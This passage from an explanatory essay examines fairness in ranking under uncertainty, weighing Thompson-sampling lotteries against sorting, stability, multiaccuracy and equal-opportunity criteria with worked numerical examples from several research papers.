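None of these differences is statistically significant, and Singh and colleagues conclude that fairness did not appear to make the ranking much less useful. The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Users of the fair ranking read 28% fewer abstracts and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars, losses that would matter to any website if they were real. The share of users who added anything to their calendar was 24% with the expected-merit ranking and 20% with the fair one. A 95% confidence interval for that difference runs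 from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 4, so fairness could have cut the share almost in half or raised it modestly.

Users in the fair group did make more bookmarks, but a few people account for the increase. In that group, 13 users made about 152 bookmarks, compared with about 68 from 16 users in the other group. The number of pages viewed is almost identical, but it is a poor measure of usefulness because people may also keep scrolling when they haven't found what they want. These users saw about 54 papers each on average, so they often still had a chance of seeing a good paper that the lottery moved down 20 places, but someone who looks at only three search results would miss it.

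### Later work on the trade-off

In *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking*, Heuss, Cohen and colleagues (2023) used uncertainty to reduce how much usefulness a ranking gives up for a different kind of fairness. They wanted web searches that have nothing to do with gender to return fewer gender-biased texts. Their method raises the score of each neutral text by a chosen number of standard deviations, lowers the score of each biased text in the same way, and sorts again. Texts therefore change places mainly where their original order was uncertain.

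On 215 such queries, the neutrality score of the top ten results rose from 0.858 to 0.938, while NDCG over the top hundred fell from 0.32 to 0.31. Three other methods with the same NDCG reached neutrality scores between 0.898 and 0.920. Shifting all scores by a constant amount worked less well, particularly further down the list, which suggests that the uncertainty estimates helped. When Heuss and colleagues allowed NDCG to fall to 0.30, neutrality rose to 0.970, but this required shifts of seven standard deviations, which is more than any reasonable doubt about relevance would justify. They say the method works best up to about four.

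This method gives up little usefulness partly because it meets a weaker requirement. It produces a fixed order and never swaps two neutral texts, however unsure the model is about which is better. For Singh and colleagues, that uncertainty gives the lower-ranked text a claim to a higher place.

Sorting by scores can also waste utility. Shubham Singh and colleagues prove this for a common measure of fairness between groups, even when the scores are random, because each score depends on the item alone while the fairness of a list depends on all the items in it. They found that searching over several partly built rankings at once came much closer to the best trade-offs. Their proof doesn't cover φ-fairness, but in the three-agent example the linear program similarly beats the mixing policy by choosing the whole table of probabilities together.

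Evidence from real users remains scarce. *FARE* (2026) re-ranks personalised financial content and scales its fairness corrections by uncertainty, but no user saw the re-ranked lists, so its utility loss is a model's estimate. *FARE* also defines fairness as meeting exposure targets, so it uses Thompson sampling as its example of ranking without any fairness rule. The utility loss measured under one definition of fairness is therefore weak evidence of the loss under another.

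All these figures are averages, and a single random ranking can be much worse. Ganguly (2026) studied how much one such ranking can change a list's total discounted relevance in *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers*. The change depends on where the relevant items start and how far they move. If the only relevant item drops from first place to fifth, the total falls by 61%, whereas a drop from 50th to 54th lowers it by about 2%.

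Ganguly tested a formula for this risk on three randomised rankers from a 2022 fairness competition, with 48 queries and lists of 20 items. He used ten sampled rankings per query to estimate how far each ranker moves items, then predicted an upper limit on the change in each of the other rankings. The limit held for most small changes. Most failures were among the largest changes, typically when a relevant item near the top fell a long way.

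## Is a lottery over imperfect merit estimates fair to everyone ranked?

An online shop ranks the same products thousands of times, so a lottery gives each product close to its due share of high places. An employer filling one job draws only once, and Singh and colleagues grant that a lottery feels less natural there. If the evidence for two applicants is equally good, a coin flip is fair beforehand because each has the same chance, but afterwards only one has the job.

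Outsiders also can't check whether a single draw was honest. If a shop must put product A first 59% of the time, an auditor who looks at 1,000 rankings should find A first in about 56% to 62% of them, and would notice if the shop did so 65% of the time. An auditor who sees only one hiring decision can't tell an honest draw from favouritism, because either could have produced the same result.

Singh and colleagues reply that a lottery is still fairer than an arbitrary fixed choice. An employer who prefers a 3.91 grade average to a 3.90 is also choosing more or less at random, but by a rule that is easy to defend. They suggest that many decision makers care more about making a defensible decision than a fair one.

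This is persuasive for near-ties but less so when the evidence favours one side. Suppose A is better than B with probability 59%. If the employer always picks A, the worse applicant gets the job 41% of the time, and the wronged applicant is always B. If the employer instead picks A 59% of the time and B 41% of the time, the worse applicant gets the job 0.59 × 0.41 + 0.41 × 0.59 = 48% of the time, and A and B are wronged equally often. Anyone who wants as few wronged applicants as possible should prefer always picking A.

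### What a fixed rule cannot do

Devic, Korolova and colleagues (2024), again including Kempe, defend lotteries differently in *Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions*. They start from a model that gives each agent a probability for each of several labels, such as "irrelevant", "suitable" and "extremely relevant". A ranking rule turns these predictions into a table of placement probabilities, and they require two things of the rule.

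Anonymity requires that if two agents swap predictions, they also swap their rows in the table. No fixed rule can do this when two agents have identical predictions. Swapping the predictions changes nothing, so the rule returns the same order, but anonymity requires the agents to change places. This problem is minor, because tossing a coin for exact ties would solve it.

The other requirement, stability, is more demanding. It says that for some constant γ,

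largest change in any placement probability ≤ γ × total change in the predictions

The total is the sum of the changes in every agent's label probabilities. Suppose a fixed rule gives different orders for two sets of predictions. If the predictions move gradually from one set to the other, the order must jump somewhere. At that point, a tiny change in the predictions moves a placement probability from 0 to 1, so no γ is large enough. The only stable fixed rules are therefore those that return the same order for all predictions.

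The Thompson sampling ranking is anonymous and stable with γ = 1. Suppose a model gives two applicants a 51% and a 49% chance of being qualified, and retraining it reverses the numbers. Sorting by these estimates would reverse the order, while under Thompson sampling the first applicant's chance of coming first would fall from 51% to 49%.

But only the probabilities are stable. Two separate draws from the same lottery put these two applicants in different orders about half the time, even if the model hasn't changed. Stability is therefore a form of fairness that applies before the draw, and it doesn't help an applicant who loses a one-off draw.

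Fixed rankings can also be more stable than the theorem suggests, because one near-tie is enough to make a rule unstable. In *Local Stability of Rankings*, Campbell and Moskovitch (2026) measure stability separately for each item. In an invented ranking of computer science departments, the top one would fall to third place with four fewer papers on computer systems, but would fall to fourth only with 17 fewer. Most of the top ten universities in CSRankings, a real ranking based on publications, were fairly stable. Such results support a lottery within clusters of similar items more than a lottery over the whole list.

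Devic and colleagues tested stability on US census data, predicting who has a job, and on student records, predicting who drops out. For each dataset they trained 15 pairs of neural networks that differed only through chance in training, and compared how each pair ranked the same 30 people. The largest change in any person's probability of getting a given position averaged about 0.01 for the Thompson sampling ranking. For sorting it averaged 0.95 on the census data and 0.68 on the student records.

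This measure exaggerates the contrast. A fixed order scores 1 even if only two neighbours swap places. In a lottery over 30 people, the average placement probability is 0.033, so a change of 0.01 is about 30% of the average.

Stability also made the rankings considerably less useful. On a scale from 0 for the worst order to 1 for the best, the Thompson sampling ranking scored about 0.73 on the census data and 0.86 on the student records, while a random order scored about 0.55 on both. The lottery kept about 40% of sorting's advantage over a random order on the census data and two thirds on the student records. One likely reason is that merit in these tasks is an outcome, such as having a job, which stays uncertain for each person even when the model is good. The mixing policy recovers some usefulness, but at φ = 0.9 a tiny change in the predictions can still move a placement probability by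 0.1.

### When the estimates are biased

A lottery is only as fair as the probabilities behind it. Suppose product A averages 3.9 stars and product B averages 3.8, but B would average 4.0 if reviewers didn't mark it down because of who sells it. With ten reviews each, B should rank above A 59% of the time but does so only 41% of the time. With a thousand reviews each, those figures become 99% and 1%. More reviews with the same bias make the ranking less fair, because the principal becomes more confident in the mistaken belief that A is better.

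Singh and colleagues defend leaving value judgements to Γ on the grounds that every algorithm favours some agents over others, whether or not anyone has written down why. An example with invented numbers shows what writing down the reason would add for their admissions officer, who wants to adjust for wealthy applicants' tutoring.

Say she thinks tutoring adds 40 points on average. If she subtracts 40 from a wealthy applicant's 1400, that applicant has 1360 and always ranks above a poorer applicant with 1350. But if she also thinks the boost varies between people with a standard deviation of 30 points, the wealthy applicant has only a 63% chance of being the better one, ignoring other errors in the scores. She has to state both numbers to write down Γ, and a critic with data on tutoring can challenge either.

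Heuss and colleagues instead correct for historic bias at the ranking stage, by shifting scores by a chosen number of standard deviations. That number can also be inspected, but evidence can't refute it because it isn't a claim about merit.

An explicit Γ makes bias easier to discuss but not necessarily easier to detect. The 2024 paper by Devic and colleagues helps with detection by linking the ranking's fairness to multiaccuracy, a property of the predictions that an auditor can test against later outcomes. Predictions are multiaccurate if they are right on average for each of a chosen set of groups. If 30% of women aged 45 to 65 are suitable, the predictions for them must average 30%. Under the paper's theorem, members of each chosen group then get, on average, the same chance of each place as they would if the ranking used everyone's true probabilities.

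The proof relies on prediction errors cancelling out. An agent's chance of coming third, for example, depends on its own label and its competitors' labels. The competitors are a random sample of the population, and the predictions for the population are right on average. The agent's own predicted probabilities are used as weights in an average, so predictions that are too high for some members of a group offset those that are too low for others. The proof assumes that the agents' labels are independent.

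Sorting has no such guarantee. If two types of applicant are equally good but the model rates them at 51% and 49%, sorting puts an applicant of the higher-rated type first whenever the list contains one, and it would do the same if the error were only a millionth of a percentage point.

For long lists, however, the theorem's bound is loose. It limits the error in a group's placement probabilities to L × n × α, where L is the number of labels, n the number of agents and α the largest average error in the predictions. Under any ranking rule, this error is at most 1/n, because each place goes to one agent in n. With two labels and 100 agents, the bound is therefore below that maximum only if α is below 0.00005.

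A model can be accurate for a group and still be unfair to individuals in it. Suppose half of a group is certainly qualified and the other half certainly isn't. A model that gives everyone in the group a 50% chance of being qualified is right on average, but a lottery based on it gives the qualified half the same chances as the rest. Checking accuracy in smaller groups helps but takes more data, and only a perfect model would pass the check for every individual.

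The theorem also assumes the recorded labels are correct. If a biased manager writes the performance reviews, a model can predict them perfectly and reproduce the bias. Devic and colleagues leave biased uncertainty to future work.

### Who pays for not knowing?

Even unbiased estimates can be less precise for some groups than for others. Singh and colleagues argue that their rule gives principals a reason to fix this. In their example, a job portal recommends one candidate. The majority group contains one candidate with merit 1, whom the portal can identify. The minority group has n candidates, one of whom has a slightly higher merit of 1 + ε, but the portal cannot identify which one. Everyone else has merit 0.

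An unconstrained portal recommends the majority candidate. A fully fair portal never recommends that candidate, who is certainly not the best, and instead recommends each minority candidate with probability 1/n. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, the portals' expected utilities are as follows.

| | Unconstrained portal | Fully fair portal |
|---|---|---|
| With current information | 1 | 1.01 / 100 = 0.0101 |
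| With perfect information | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

The fair portal has about a hundred times as much to gain from identifying the best minority candidate. Until it does, 99% of its recommendations go to people with no merit. So the example is also an argument against full fairness when the portal can't get better information.

Singh and colleagues ask whether fairness always strengthens the incentive to learn more. It never weakens the incentive to get perfect information, because both principals end up with the same utility and the fair one never starts with more. But it can weaken the incentive to get partial information. Suppose the safe agent A again has merit 1, the long shot B now has a 1% chance of merit 100, and a test would reveal that B's chance is really either 2% or 0%, with equal probability. Both principals start with an expected utility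 of 1. After the test, the unconstrained one picks B if the result is good and A if it is bad, for an average of (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5, a gain of 0.5. The fair one can pick B only 2% of the time even after a good result, so its average rises to just 1.01, a gain of 0.01.

### Equal chances for the qualified

Rastogi and Joachims (2024) later argued in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* that the Thompson sampling ranking doesn't deal with this problem. They consider rankings that set the order in which human reviewers read candidates' files. Each candidate is either qualified or not, and the reviewer finds out which by reading the file. A qualified candidate loses out if the reviewer stops before reaching them.

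They imagine 12,000 applicants for 500 college places. Of the 10,000 majority applicants, the model gives 1,000 a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each of them a 10% chance. These probabilities are correct on average for each group. Yet admitting the applicants with the highest probabilities gives all 500 places to majority applicants, although about 200 of the minority applicants are qualified.

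Rastogi and Joachims don't report what Thompson sampling would do here, but a short calculation from their numbers gives the answer. The lottery draws "qualified" or "not qualified" for each applicant and puts those with a "qualified" draw on top, in random order. The expected number of such draws is

1,000 × 0.9 + 9,000 × 0.01 + 2,000 × 0.1 = 900 + 90 + 200 = 1,190

An applicant who draws "qualified" therefore reaches the top 500 with a probability of about 500 / 1,190 = 0.42. A minority applicant who really is qualified draws "qualified" only 10% of the time, so their chance of reaching the top 500 is 0.1 × 0.42, or about 4%. Of the 990 qualified majority applicants, 900 draw "qualified" 90% of the time and the other 90 do so 1% of the time, for an average of 82%. Their average chance of reaching the top 500 is therefore 0.82 × 0.42, or about 34%.

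The minority group has 17% of the qualified applicants, and the lottery gives it 17% of the top 500 places, or 84. But only about 8 of those 84 applicants are qualified, because the model's estimates don't separate the group's qualified applicants from the rest. About 341 of the majority's 416 are qualified.

The equal-opportunity criterion of Rastogi and Joachims counts qualified people instead of places. For every k, the top k should contain, in expectation, the same fraction of each group's qualified members. The gap between the two fractions measures unfairness. A random order has no gap on average but is nearly useless to the reviewer, so Rastogi and Joachims look for a more useful ranking with the same property.

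Rastogi and Joachims's algorithm sorts each group by probability and then merges the two lists. For each place, it compares the next candidate from each group and picks the one that leaves the smaller gap. They illustrate it with 25 candidates for a medical trial, where each group should contain four eligible people. Group A has detailed test results, and its best candidates have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Group B has no such tests, and its best candidates have probabilities of 0.6.

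Starting with A would give that group 0.9 / 4 = 0.225 of its eligible members, while starting with B gives 0.6 / 4 = 0.15, so B goes first because it leaves the smaller gap between the groups. Adding an A candidate then leaves a gap of 0.075, whereas a second B would leave 0.30, so A goes second. The same comparison puts B third and A fourth. The algorithm keeps the gap below a limit, about 0.19 here, that depends only on the top candidate in each group. It finds nearly as many qualified candidates as any ranking with the same gap could.

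After four places, the gap is 0.83 for sorting, 0.29 for Thompson sampling and 0.15 for the new method. But the 0.29 comes from one typical draw. Averaged over the whole lottery, the gap is about 0.10, smaller than the new method's. Single draws also affect the paper's simulations. When uncertainty differed most between the groups, even a completely random order scored 5.96 for unfairness, compared with 11.77 for Thompson sampling and 1.07 for the new method. Part of the lottery's poor score is due to the luck of single draws, which matters for one-off decisions but not for repeated ones.

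Luck doesn't explain the gap in the college example, which averages about 30 percentage points. Removing it with the new method requires a large trade-off.

| | Sorting | Thompson sampling | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority applicants who reach the top 500 | 45% | 34% | 16% |
| Qualified minority applicants who reach the top 500 | 0% | 4% | 16% |
| Qualified applicants in the top 500 | 450 | 349 | 192 |

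The equal-opportunity ranking gives the minority about 323 of the top 500 places to compensate for the model's uncertainty. If the college reads until it finds 500 qualified applicants, it must read about 556 applications with sorting, 716 with Thompson sampling and 1,302 with equal opportunity. The extra reading under equal opportunity gives qualified applicants in both groups a 42% chance on average, the same as in a lottery among all the qualified. The college also learns more about the minority applicants, which can improve its next model.

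Thompson sampling gives each applicant the chance of a high rank that the evidence about them supports. The equal-opportunity criterion protects a group's qualified members as a whole, but it still sorts applicants within each group by their probability of being qualified. Under this criterion, a reader who stopped after 1,302 applications would never see the 90 qualified majority applicants with a rating of 1%, whereas Thompson sampling gives each of them a small chance of a place near the top. Rastogi and Joachims acknowledge that their method doesn't improve fairness within groups.

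The newer criterion also requires the principal to know everyone's group, and its guarantee assumes calibration within groups, meaning that 10% of the applicants in a group who get a 10% rating are qualified. But if the model halved every minority applicant's probability, the equal-opportunity ranking would stay the same, because the algorithm uses only each applicant's share of the group's total. Under Thompson sampling, the same error would reduce a qualified minority applicant's chance of reaching the top 500 from about 4% to 2%. An error that affects only a group's best members would distort both rankings.

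Rastogi and Joachims also assume that reviewers always recognise a qualified applicant. If reviewers wrongly rejected half of the qualified minority applicants they read, those applicants would be half as likely to be admitted as qualified majority applicants, even if the ranking treated both groups equally. A model trained on such decisions would learn to count the rejected applicants as unqualified.
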